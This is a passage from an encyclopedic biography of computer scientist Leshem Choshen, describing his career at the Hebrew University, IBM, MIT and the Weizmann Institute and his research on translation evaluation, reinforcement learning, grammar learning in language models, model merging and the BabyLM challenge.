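# Leshem Choshen: career and research in natural language processing

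## Career: the Hebrew University, IBM, MIT and the Weizmann Institute

Leshem Choshen is an Israeli computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began working for IBM Research while still a student, and became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM in 2023. In December 2025, the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, announced that he would join its faculty in September 2026. His best-known work is on how many separate groups can build language models together and on more efficient ways to test them.

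A language model is a program that has learned from text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by adding each prediction to the text so far and predicting again. What it has learned is stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts little by little until the predictions improve. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, uses a very large body of general text, which Choshen described as "10,000 human lives' worth" in *Open-source language models* (2025), a Weizmann Institute profile of him as an incoming scientist. Finetuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of data for a particular task, and a university group or a small company can afford it.

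Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because of the software that runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project with Choshen as its last-named author, gives the example of the model LLaMA 65B, for which different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8.

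It bothers Choshen that few organizations can pay for pretraining. He told the Weizmann Institute that whoever controls a technology that does everything has immense power. The biography in *Communal AI* (2025), the Technion's notice for a talk he gave in Haifa that January, credits him with helping to create both model merging and the BabyLM challenge. Model merging combines the weights of several finetuned models into one without training on all their data together. Other groups published similar ideas at around the same time. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to train good models on a number of words that a child might realistically encounter, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains.

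### Studies in Jerusalem

Choshen grew up in Jerusalem and graduated from the Hebrew University Secondary School in 2009. After a period in the army, he studied for a bachelor's degree in cognition and computer sciences at the Hebrew University from 2013 to 2016. During those years he also worked as a translator from English and Arabic into Hebrew, for an online agency and for Israel's Channel 1 television, and he later did his doctorate on machine translation. The dates and the translation job are from his own *Curriculum Vitae*.

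He began a master's degree in 2015, before finishing his bachelor's, and completed it in 2017 as valedictorian. Choshen's CV lists the degree as an M.A. in cognition sciences, while the Weizmann Institute describes it as an MSc focused on natural language processing. His prizes from the period suggest that both descriptions are partly right. One was for a poster on how to score programs that correct grammatical errors. Another was for a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and so has to decide when an untried action is worth the risk. Reinforcement learning has roots in psychology as well as computer science.

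Choshen began a doctorate in computer science under Omri Abend in 2017. The thesis, *Improving Neural Machine Translation Using Semantic Structure* (2023), is about whether a translation program does better with an explicit analysis of what a sentence means. The Hebrew University and Choshen both give 2023 as the year of graduation, while the Weizmann Institute gives 2022. A gap between finishing the thesis and receiving the degree could account for the difference.

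By his own count, Choshen managed up to 17 projects in parallel between 2017 and 2021 and guided about a dozen students. In 2019, he began a collaboration with Google Research that continued after he graduated. He told the Weizmann Institute that he had started posting on social media because he saw very little science there in Hebrew. He later used it to share his own and colleagues' findings. During his doctorate, he also founded media groups at the university's computer science school and at IBM.

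### Project Debater

Choshen began working for IBM in 2016, while he was a master's student, and continued throughout his doctorate. Until 2021 he was a researcher on Project Debater, IBM's attempt to build a machine that could hold a formal debate with a person. Noam Slonim, a scientist at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, led the project.

The system first debated in public in San Francisco in June 2018, against two experienced Israeli debaters, Noa Ovadia on subsidies for space exploration and Dan Zafrir on telemedicine. A larger public debate followed in February 2019, also in San Francisco, against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The two events are probably why Choshen dates the first debate between human and machine to 2018 and the Technion biography to 2019.

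In the 2019 debate, the machine argued that governments should subsidize preschool, and Natarajan argued against the subsidies. Both sides received the motion 15 minutes before they began. Each gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. The audience voted before and after, and the winner was the side that persuaded more people. Natarajan won, as support for the subsidies fell from 79 to 62 percent and opposition rose from 13 to 30 percent. In a separate question, more of the audience said the machine had added to their knowledge of the subject than said the same of Natarajan.

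Slonim, Choshen and more than fifty authors in all described the system in *An autonomous debating system*, which the journal *Nature* published in March 2021 and put on its cover. It was not a single language model of the kind that now runs a chatbot. It was a chain of separate components:

- One component searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the topic or gave evidence for one, and judged which side each sentence supported.
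- Another held general arguments that fit many different debates. A proposal to ban a product, for instance, nearly always raises the worry that a black market will replace the legal one.
- A third handled rebuttal. It assembled claims that the opponent was likely to make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and answered the ones it found.
- The last component removed repetition, grouped the surviving arguments by theme and arranged them into a speech.

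Slonim and colleagues also had people rate opening speeches on dozens of topics. The system's speeches scored higher than those of the other automatic methods but lower than those of human experts. The researchers argued that debate is a harder kind of test for AI than chess or Go because no rule settles who has won, so the decision falls to audiences, who disagree.

Choshen was one researcher in a large team. His part is clearest in *Will It Blend?* (2018), a paper by Eyal Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues on the first of the components above, the search for evidence. A program learns to recognize evidence from labeled examples. Careful labels made by people are slow and expensive to produce, while labels that a program assigns by simple rules are plentiful but often wrong. The paper offered a way to combine the two in training, so that the program gained from both the accuracy of the human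 labels and the quantity of the automatic ones. Choshen lists it among IBM's top research papers of 2018, and it is probably the paper that won the IBM best-paper award that the Weizmann Institute lists for that year. In 2018 he also helped organize a workshop on argument mining, the researchers' term for this kind of search.

The project mattered to Choshen's later career partly because Slonim, Yoav Katz and Elad Venezian, who all worked on Debater, coauthored the merging studies he published from IBM a few years later.

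### Leading a team at IBM

From 2021 to 2023 Choshen was a project lead at IBM Research, with a team of about five researchers and some supporting staff. He was still a doctoral student for most of that time, but his IBM work had little to do with his thesis, which put linguistic knowledge into a system built only for translation. At IBM he worked on reusing models, because thousands of people were already finetuning the same few pretrained models for their own purposes and no one else was using the results.

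The IBM patents on Choshen's CV include a 2022 filing for a system that chooses which model to finetune and a 2023 filing for automatic training on a very large number of tasks at once. In 2021, IBM had identified ColD Fusion, a scheme in which contributors finetune copies of a shared model and merge the results, as a project with great potential. Choshen also contributed to Label Sleuth, a 2022 tool that lets people with no machine learning training build a text classifier in a few hours, and received an IBM technical achievement award for it in 2023.

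The topics of his invited talks changed over the same years. In 2022 he was still speaking at the Technion about using linguistic knowledge to generate text, but at the University of North Carolina that year he spoke about "recycling" finetuned models. His 2023 lecture tour of American universities and companies included MIT, Cornell, New York University and Google.

### MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab

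In 2023 Choshen, who had worked for IBM since 2016, moved abroad for a postdoctoral post at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The post gave him an academic base while he stayed with IBM. He calls it "MIT-IBM", while the Weizmann Institute places him in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. IBM and MIT set up the Watson lab in 2017, when IBM committed $240 million to it over ten years. Its projects bring together MIT professors, their students and IBM scientists, who publish most of their findings.

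During these years he wrote about predicting the performance of large models with Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor, and about smaller and cheaper benchmarks with Mikhail Yurochkin, then at IBM. He spent much of the rest of his time organizing other people's research. He started BabyLM and has helped run it since, and in 2024 he helped organize a model merging competition at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He also taught an undergraduate course in reinforcement learning at Reichman University, in Israel, in 2023 and 2024.

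His main awards are a Clore scholarship for doctoral students (2019), the Blavatnik Award for the most promising PhD, the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence's prize for the best dissertation (2023) and a Rothschild postdoctoral fellowship (2023). Choshen dates the Blavatnik award to 2022, while the Weizmann Institute dates it to 2023. The institute also lists a Fulbright postdoctoral fellowship, but Choshen calls himself a "nominee". According to his Technion biography, he was "chosen for" the Fulbright, which leaves open whether he took it up.

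### The Weizmann appointment and his present role

The Weizmann Institute announced on December 31, 2025, that Choshen would join its Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics in September 2026 as a principal investigator, leading his own research group. He had several offers in Israel. According to the profile, Weizmann attracted him because it was willing to fund pure research and would leave him free to work with industry and to decide what and when he would teach. The freedom to work with industry is of practical importance to him because he has combined research with work at a company throughout his career.

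It is harder to establish whether he has started. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which reports experiments on whether users' corrections help a model improve its answers, appeared in September 2026, the month of the planned move. It lists Choshen's affiliations as IBM Research, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, but not Weizmann. This is only weak evidence that he had not yet moved, because authors usually name the institution where they did the work, and this work must have begun well before September. The paper is better evidence that he has kept his connection with IBM, which he also gave as an affiliation in June 2026 on the paper by Batzner and colleagues. The announcement of December 2025 remains the firmest evidence for the Weizmann post.

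## Doctoral research with Omri Abend: judging and training systems that write

Omri Abend, who supervised Choshen's doctorate and still publishes with him, studies how to represent the meaning of language in a form that computers can use. He also works on computer models of how children acquire language, according to his Hebrew University faculty profile, *Dr. Omri Abend*. Abend and his own doctoral supervisor, Ari Rappoport, developed Universal Conceptual Cognitive Annotation (UCCA), a scheme for marking up the meaning of a sentence. It divides the sentence into scenes, each an action or state with its participants. "I saw the dog that barked" has two scenes, one in which I see the dog and one in which the dog barks.

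UCCA is designed to ignore grammar. Two languages can order their words differently and still describe the same scenes, so the scheme looked promising for translation. By the time Abend, Dvir and colleagues (2020) offered other researchers a tutorial, *Tutorial at COLING 2020 Cross-lingual Semantic Representation for NLP with UCCA*, there were annotated texts in English, German and French.

Choshen's thesis, *Improving Neural Machine Translation Using Semantic Structure*, started from the idea that a translation program should not have to learn sentence structure from examples alone. His other papers with Abend from those years deal with how to score a program's writing, how to train the program to write better, and how much grammar a language model learns without help.

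### Building sentence structure while translating

A neural translation program has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word or word fragment at a time. A standard decoder represents each word using only the words before it. In *Enhancing the Transformer Decoder with Transition-based Syntax*, Choshen and Abend (2021) give the example of translating the German "John löschte die Kohlen" as "John put the coals out". When the decoder writes "put", the word could still mean "lay". The meaning "extinguish" becomes clear only with "out", when a standard decoder can no longer revise its representation of "put". The paper first circulated as *Transition based Graph Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* and appeared under its new title in 2022.

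Choshen and Abend changed the decoder in two ways. It recomputes its representations of all the words so far whenever it adds another, so "out" can alter the representation of "put". It also writes grammatical links between the words. After "put", it writes an instruction making "John" the subject of the verb. After "coals", it attaches "the" to "coals" and makes "coals" the object. After "out", it joins "out" to "put" as part of the same verb. A fixed procedure turns these instructions into a graph, which the decoder uses along with the words to choose what to write next.

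The links come from Universal Dependencies, which describes grammar rather than meaning, so this decoder fits the thesis title only loosely. Choshen and Abend chose the scheme because it covers more than 100 languages, and pointed out that the same decoder could build graphs of meaning.

They measured the results mainly with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. Medium-sized models gained 0.7 to 1.1 points on average, translating between English and German in both directions and from English into Russian. A larger model, which they tried only from English into German, did not gain overall. But it matched or beat the standard decoder in 18 of 20 comparisons on sentences picked for their difficulty, in which separated words such as "put ... out" correspond to a single word in the other language. Most of these gains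 were around a point or less, though on one set, of German verbs with separable particles, the score rose from 4.14 to 8.37.

A bigger model therefore seems to make up for the missing structure on ordinary sentences but not on the hard ones. More data may have a similar effect. When the researchers added a large amount of noisy web text to the Russian training data, the advantage shrank. They could not tell whether the extra text had made the grammatical links less necessary or had filled them with errors.

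*Semantics-aware Attention Improves Neural Machine Translation* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) is closer to the thesis title because it uses UCCA itself. The translation program has several "attention heads", which determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers restricted one head in the encoder to words from the same scene. In one Russian example, the standard program wrongly applied a clause about children who "never got out" to the yard they played in, and the program with the restricted head translated it correctly.

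The improvement was consistent across four target languages but often tiny. From English into German, the average gain over ten test sets was less than a tenth of a BLEU point. Slobodkin and colleagues expected the method to help most where related words are far apart, but the gain there was only slightly larger. All these programs were small, with four to six layers, and were trained only on translated sentences. They predate the use of general language models for translation.

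### Why a good correction can get a bad score

BLEU is a reference-based metric, which means it compares a program's text with one or more reference texts written by people. An excellent translation can score badly because the reference uses different words. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (2018), Choshen and Abend measured this problem for programs that correct the writing of language learners.

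One learner wrote, "This is especially to people who are overseas." Two annotators corrected this, one to "especially true for people" and the other to "especially relevant to people". A program that wrote "especially important for people" would be just as correct, but "important" would match neither annotator's word. Most of the programs in the study left the sentence unchanged, and none supplied the missing word. Others replaced "to" with "for", "people" with "peoples", or "people" with "the people".

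Choshen and Abend collected corrections from crowd workers for 52 sentences of 15 words or fewer. To account for valid corrections that nobody had offered, they used a statistical method first developed to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered. They estimated that a sentence has an average of 1,351 valid corrections. Only one or two of these were common enough for at least a tenth of people to choose them. A quarter of the time, a person would choose a correction that fewer than one in a thousand people would make.

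The figure of 1,351 is probably somewhat high, because other workers accepted only 78 percent of the rarest corrections. The conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect program that always gives a valid correction and chooses it as a person would. With two references per sentence, the usual number at the time, it scored only 0.42 out of 1 on the standard metric. Even with 20 references, its output exactly matched one of them only about half the time.

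Other researchers had proposed dividing each program's score by a human corrector's score. That would work if the metric lowered all scores equally, but two existing programs scored higher than the simulated perfect one by making only a few, safe changes.

Choshen and Abend explained this with a simple inequality. Suppose that a program suspects a phrase is wrong. If it leaves the phrase alone, it earns credit only when the suspicion is mistaken, which has a probability of 1 − *p*(detect). If it makes a change, it earns credit only when the change is valid and a reference happens to contain it, which has a probability of *p*(correct) × *p*(coverage). Leaving the phrase alone pays whenever

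*p*(correct) × *p*(coverage) < 1 − *p*(detect).

A program might be right 80 percent of the time when it suspects an error and find a valid correction 60 percent of the time. If the references cover 30 percent of valid corrections, making a change has an 18 percent chance of earning credit, and doing nothing has a 20 percent chance. With complete references, a change would have a 60 percent chance, and doing nothing would still have 20 percent. A developer who tunes the program for the best score will therefore end up with one that corrects too little.

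Real programs behaved as the inequality predicts. Human annotators changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no program did so in more than five. The programs came closest to the human rate on errors with few possible corrections, such as spelling and plural endings, and fell furthest behind on errors with many, such as a badly chosen verb or noun.

It is harder to show that the metric caused the programs to make so few changes, since choosing a verb is also more difficult than fixing a plural. No collection of texts had enough references to retrain a program, so Choshen and Abend took one program's 100 best candidates for each sentence and selected the one that scored highest. As they added references, the selected candidates changed more words. This supports their explanation, though they were selecting among finished corrections rather than training a program.

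The problem also affected programs that rewrite sentences in simpler language, for which the estimate was even higher, at 2,636 valid versions per sentence. Choshen and Abend concluded that no practical number of references would be enough. In a separate paper that year, they proposed an additional measure that compares the meaning of a correction with that of the original sentence and needs no reference.

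### Training by reward

Translation programs ordinarily learn to predict each word of a human translation from the words before it. They are not trained to continue from their own mistakes, and the training does not directly optimize the score researchers later use to judge them. Reinforcement learning seemed to solve both problems. The program produces its own translation, receives a reward such as the BLEU score, and adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded translations more likely.

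Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described the method as effective but unstable, and used it to reach the best result at the time on a Chinese-to-English test. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), however, noted that strong programs were difficult to improve this way. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether the reward caused the gains at all.

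Their answer includes a proof about minimum risk training, one of the most common methods. At each step, the program samples a few translations, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and raises the average reward within that sample. Researchers sometimes described this as approximately raising the expected reward, the average over everything the program might write.

A small counterexample proves that it is something else. A program has three possible outputs, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and one adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the outputs are θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ². The expected reward is then θ + 0.5(1 − θ − 2θ²), which is highest when θ is 0.25. Minimum risk training with samples of two outputs settles at about 0.295. The loss is slight, since the expected reward falls only from 0.5625 to about 0.5605, but the example shows that the method is not guaranteed to find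 the best setting, however long the training lasts.

REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, does guarantee steady progress, but Choshen and colleagues found it far too slow. It raises the probability of whatever the program samples in proportion to the reward, so words that the program rarely samples are rarely rewarded. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 word fragments, the right fragment became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability barely changed in a million steps. In a real translation program, the right fragment ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the program's first choice was wrong.

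The researchers then ran a control experiment on German-to-English translation. Training with a real reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, while giving every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, raised it to 30.72.

A constant reward should have no effect on average over a very large number of samples. But training uses few samples, and nearly all of them are words the program already favors, so those words become even more likely. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for at least part of the gains others had credited to the reward.

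In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison in two situations. In one, the program received rewards on the data it had already trained on. In the other, it had trained on one kind of text and had to adapt to another. The table gives BLEU scores, with a range where they tried several versions of the method.

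| Experiment | Before | Real reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | 30.31 | 30.73 | 30.72 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, familiar text | 34.12 | 34.15–34.68 | 34.13 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new kind of text | 20.35 | 21.58–27.08 | 20.35 |

On the new kind of text, real rewards raised scores by as much as 6.7 points, while a constant reward did not raise them at all. The constant reward also made the program's predictions more peaked than the real rewards did, so peaked predictions cannot explain the improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that words far down the list could rise if the program sampled unlikely words more often. Subtracting the average reward also helped, because training could then push the program away from worse-than-average translations.

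The proof that minimum risk training is biased still holds. Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept it, although the method performed best in their experiments. Both papers also report that rewards add little when a program has already learned what it can from the same data, and that the method needs a reasonably good program to start from. The broader suspicion that the reward hardly matters is not supported, because it was based on a setting in which there was little left to learn.

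In 2022, Choshen, Abend and two colleagues improved learning from rewards by using a program whose final layer started out treating similar words alike, which made the huge vocabulary easier to explore. They reported an average gain of 1.5 BLEU points. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training language models, and Choshen has used it to train models to state their confidence more accurately.

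### The order in which models learn grammar

Children tend to acquire the grammar of their language in a similar order, and linguists use that order as evidence of how the mind represents grammar. Studying language models in the same way first requires knowing whether different models also learn grammar in a similar order. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) examined this question in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*.

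They used a benchmark called BLiMP, which has 67 tests of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable, as in "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on all 67 tests at many points during training, then calculated how closely one model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matched another's.

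Four copies of a small model that started from different random weights learned to pass the tests in almost the same order. A larger model of the same design learned faster, so the researchers compared the two at points where they predicted text equally well. Their results had a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice of training text (news, film subtitles or web pages) made more difference than the random start, but this effect shrank as training went on. Finished models from other groups, including one with an older design, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with the small model.

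This could have happened because some tests were easier for any program. To check, the researchers included 5-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences and have no neural network. Among the neural models, the average score predicted fairly well which parts of grammar a model had learned, but a 5-gram model with the same average score as a neural model had different strengths and weaknesses.

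Early in training, the models relied on which words were common and which had just appeared. They only later became sensitive to word order and sentence structure. On some tests, the models did well while they followed crude rules, and their accuracy fell as training continued and they stopped relying on those rules. One of these tests requires a choice between words such as "she" and "herself", and a program can get a perfect score by always choosing "she".

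Such shortcuts make the result harder to interpret. A program that uses only word frequency answers seven of the 67 tests perfectly and gets every answer wrong on eight others. Some of the shared order may therefore come from shared shortcuts rather than grammar. The models were also small and the tests were only in English, so the study does not show whether today's much larger models follow the same path.

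The models resembled one another more than they resembled people. As training went on, the tests that were hard for the models increasingly matched the ones people found hard, but the correlation stayed below 0.5. The comparison was with people judging finished sentences, and Choshen and colleagues did not test whether the models learned grammar in the order that children do.

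## Building models together: merging with Colin Raffel, BabyLM and shared feedback

During his doctorate, Choshen mostly studied how to train or judge a single system. At IBM he turned to how many separate groups could improve a model together, and his worry about who controls AI helps to explain the change. He expects those in control to use it for their own interests. He told the Weizmann Institute that Google used to direct people to information it did not control, but that people now get "a single answer to your question", and skewing that answer slightly can change what they think. He said this was much of the reason he looks at "shared ownership, shared creation", which spread the creators' power. He compared the idea to open-source software, which keeps changing as researchers, developers and users add to it.

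In July 2025 the European Commission was looking for independent experts to help it enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Choshen (2025) shared the call on the social network Bluesky, noting that the experts could not belong to a company that trains models, which he called "smart".

### Averaging models, and who did it first

Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining*, tried to turn other people's finetuned models into a better starting point than the original pretrained model. Their method was as simple as possible. For each weight, they took the average over all the finetuned models:

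*W*(fused) = (*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ) / *n*

A model's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so averaging the weights of two good models could easily produce a bad one. Choshen and colleagues admitted that there was little theory behind the method, but suspected that it worked because all the models had started from the same pretrained weights.

They tested it on a small version of T5, a language model from Google. They averaged copies finetuned on a varied set of language tasks, then finetuned the result on a task that none of the copies had seen. Average accuracy on the varied set was 68.1 percent, compared with 63.8 percent when they started from the original model. But on a set of Twitter tasks, the averaged model did slightly worse than the original, at 54.7 percent against 55.7. The paper's claim that fusing was consistently better than starting from the pretrained model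 was therefore too strong.

A simpler alternative, starting from one model finetuned on a large dataset, reached 72.8 percent on the varied set. Averaging worked best when the researchers chose the models carefully, and the average of a good pair often beat the better of the two models.

Choshen's Technion biography and Bluesky profile credit him with having "co-created model merging". His paper on merging appeared in April 2022, after Michael Matena and Colin Raffel had circulated one in November 2021 and Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues had published "Model soups" in March 2022. Averaging the weights from different points in a single training run dates back to at least 2018.

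Matena and Raffel mostly merged two models at a time, weighting each parameter by an estimate of how much the model's predictions depended on it. Wortsman and colleagues averaged image models finetuned for the same task. Both groups used the merged model as it was, while Choshen's group used it as the starting point for more finetuning. In their April paper, Choshen and colleagues described the other two projects as parallel work.

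"Co-created" is a fair description if it means that Choshen belonged to one of several groups that developed model merging within about half a year. Others published on merging finetuned models before he did, so his stronger claim is to the narrower idea of merging them to make a better base model for everyone else.

### ColD Fusion

By the end of 2022, Choshen was working with Raffel, who was then at the University of North Carolina and had led the paper that introduced T5. Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, a paper on which Raffel and Choshen were both authors, turned the single act of averaging into a cycle:

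1. A central repository offers a shared model, which at first is an ordinary pretrained model.
2. Each contributor downloads it and finetunes it on their own data, for their own purposes.
3. The contributors send back their weights but keep their data.
4. The repository averages the weights, and the result becomes the shared model for the next round.

If θᵢ is the shared model in round *i*, and contributor *c* finetunes it into θᵢ(*c*), then the next shared model θᵢ₊₁ is the average of θᵢ(*c*) over all contributors. The repository does no training. The compute-intensive work is finetuning that the contributors would have done anyway.

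The researchers tried this on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with 35 English datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, sorting texts by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They simulated eight contributors per round, each with a different dataset, and ran 30 rounds. When they finetuned the final shared model on each dataset, it scored on average 2.33 points higher than the original RoBERTa did after the same finetuning. Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2023) had reported a gain of 2.19 points in the conference version.

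Repeating the cycle accounted for much of the gain. Averaging only once improved on RoBERTa by 0.92 points, and ordinary training on all the datasets together by 1.62. The shared model was better than the original on three quarters of the datasets and lost only 1.73 points on the worst one. MUPPET, a rival model trained on a larger collection of datasets at once, lost as much as 40 points on some datasets.

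To test whether the shared model also helped people whose data had not gone into it, Don-Yehiya and colleagues held back a third of the datasets at a time. They found that the gain on these was about as large as on the datasets the contributors had used. The gain was larger when there was little data to finetune on. With only 100 labeled examples of a new task, the shared model beat RoBERTa by 6.73 points.

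All the contributors were simulated, though, and followed the same training procedure. A real project would need somewhere to host the models and a way to catch a broken or malicious one before it went into the average. It might also use more computing power than training on all the data in one place. When the researchers divided a fixed amount of data among twice as many contributors, the shared model needed about two more rounds to reach the same level. Choshen called the results "small steps towards evolving pretrained models that we create together as a community" in Munich NLP's *Collaborative pretraining and recycling finetuned models*, the announcement of a talk he gave in 2023.

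*Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* (Gueta, Venezian et al., 2023), another paper with Raffel and Choshen, partly explained why averaging works. It treated each model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Models finetuned from the same starting model occupy a connected region of that space, and the average of several of them falls inside the region, where other good models are. Finetuning from the center of the region was at least as good as finetuning from the pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average gain of 3.06 points.

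### TIES-Merging

In ColD Fusion, further finetuning can repair some of the damage that averaging does. When several specialized models are merged and used immediately, there is no further finetuning to repair it. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), another collaboration between Raffel and Choshen, examines what goes wrong in that case and proposes a remedy.

They worked with the changes that finetuning makes. If θ(init) is the set of starting weights and θ(*t*) the set after finetuning on task *t*, the change is

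τ(*t*) = θ(*t*) − θ(init).

Most of these changes were unimportant. The models did about as well when the researchers kept only the largest 20 percent and reset every other weight to its starting value. But the unimportant changes still affect an average. If one model depends on a large change to a weight that ten others barely changed, averaging nearly erases that change. Models can also change the same weight in opposite directions, which happened even with two models and became more common with more models.

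TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and it handles each weight in three steps:

- **Trim.** In each model, keep the largest changes (usually the top 20 percent) and set the others to zero.
- **Elect a sign.** Add up the remaining changes to the weight across all the models. The sign of the total, γ = sign(Σ τ(*t*)), decides whether the weight will go up or down.
- **Merge.** Average only the changes whose sign is γ, leaving out the zeros and the changes in the other direction.

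The merged model is then θ(init) + λτ(merged), where λ is a number that makes all the changes larger or smaller together.

If three models change one weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, and all three changes survive trimming, plain averaging gives +0.1, which is smaller in magnitude than any of them. TIES adds the changes to get +0.3, so it chooses the positive sign and averages only +0.6 and +0.2, giving +0.4. If a fourth model changes the weight by only +0.02, the plain average drops to +0.08, but TIES trims the tiny change and still gives +0.4.

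The table gives average scores for models merged from seven language tasks or eight image tasks. Task arithmetic, the main competing method at the time, adds up all the changes and multiplies the total by λ. Both it and TIES used held-out examples to choose their settings.

| Method | Language, smaller model | Language, larger model | Images, smaller model | Images, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
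| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Separate finetuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

TIES was the best merging method in all four cases, though only slightly on the smaller language model. Without held-out examples, TIES scored 69.7 on that model, below task arithmetic's 73.2. A single merged model is convenient, but it still scored 8 to 17 points lower than separate models for each task (bottom row), and that gap matters more than the differences between methods to anyone deciding whether to merge. Merging two tasks with TIES lowered performance very little, but each additional task made the result worse.

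In a further experiment on a different set of 11 tasks, TIES scored 66.4, while a model trained on all the tasks together scored 73.1. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from the jointly trained model instead of electing them, the merged model's score rose to 72.0. This suggests that most of the gap came from moving weights in the wrong direction. Taking the signs from a jointly trained model is impractical, since merging is supposed to replace joint training, but the result gave later researchers a target.

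Choshen's CV lists later work on related problems, including a method for compressing the changes made by finetuning, so that contributors have less to send, and a survey of systems that keep specialized models separate and pass each question to a suitable one. He also helped develop KnOTS, a method for merging LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights trained on top of a model while its original weights stay fixed. Training an adapter takes far fewer computing resources than finetuning the whole model.

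### Why some models merge badly

TIES and its successors are attempts to improve the merging formula. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai et al., 2026), which Choshen coauthored, instead examines whether some finetuned models are easier to merge than others, whatever the formula.

They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, 1,931 factual questions with eight possible answers each. It got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of the adapters corrected the mistake. They then merged each successful adapter many times with random selections of the others. An adapter's mergeability score is the fraction of these merges that kept the correct answer.

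The scores were much more spread out than they would have been if survival were a matter of luck. Some adapters kept their fact in every merge, and others lost it every time.

The best predictor was how close the original model had been to the right answer, measured as the probability it gave its preferred answer minus the probability it gave the correct one. The smaller this gap, the more likely the correction was to survive. A second experiment, on a different model, used 81 adapters for whole tasks, each at least 99 percent accurate by itself. Again, tasks that the original model already did well suffered less from merging.

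Other explanations fit the results less well. In the first experiment, the size of the weight changes barely correlated with mergeability, at about 0.1. In the second, the least mergeable adapters had unusually large changes, but there was no steady trend among the others. The choice of adapters to merge with also mattered little, since the most mergeable ones kept their facts regardless. Choshen had earlier worked with Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava on how knowledge shared between models affects a merge. The facts in the new experiment were unrelated, so the two results are compatible.

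These findings complicate the idea of building a model communally, because people would contribute to a shared model mainly to add what it lacks, which is what merging preserves worst. Rahamim and colleagues tried a partial remedy, an average weighted according to how well the original model did on each task. It preserved more of the weak tasks with little or no loss on the strong ones, but they presented it only as a proof of concept.

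Newer merging methods also did not always do better. On another small model, Qwen, more adapters got high scores with TIES than with the newer KnOTS, and plain averaging produced the most. A method that is better at combining whole tasks is evidently not always better at preserving single facts.

### BabyLM

Merging lets groups that cannot afford pretraining build on a model someone else has pretrained. The BabyLM challenge instead makes pretraining small enough for a university group to do. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter division.

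Choshen began organizing the BabyLM contest in 2022 with researchers including Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and Ethan Wilcox. The 2023 and 2024 rounds were part of CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. In 2025 BabyLM became a workshop at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing.

The small scale has a scientific purpose as well as a practical one, because a model that has read far more than any person could is a poor model of how a child learns. In *Bigger is not always better*, Choshen and his fellow organizers argued for using models trained on a human scale in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language.

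The contest had mostly been about English. In October 2025, an international group released BabyBabelLM, a collection of training text in 45 languages drawn from material children encounter. The group also published the tools it used and invited others to add to the collection. Choshen shared the announcement.

### Pooling conversations with models

A company that runs a popular chatbot can see what people ask it, where it fails and how they correct it. Outside researchers usually can't, so when they build a model together, they lack one of the main things companies use to improve theirs. To address this, Choshen proposes that users pool their conversations.

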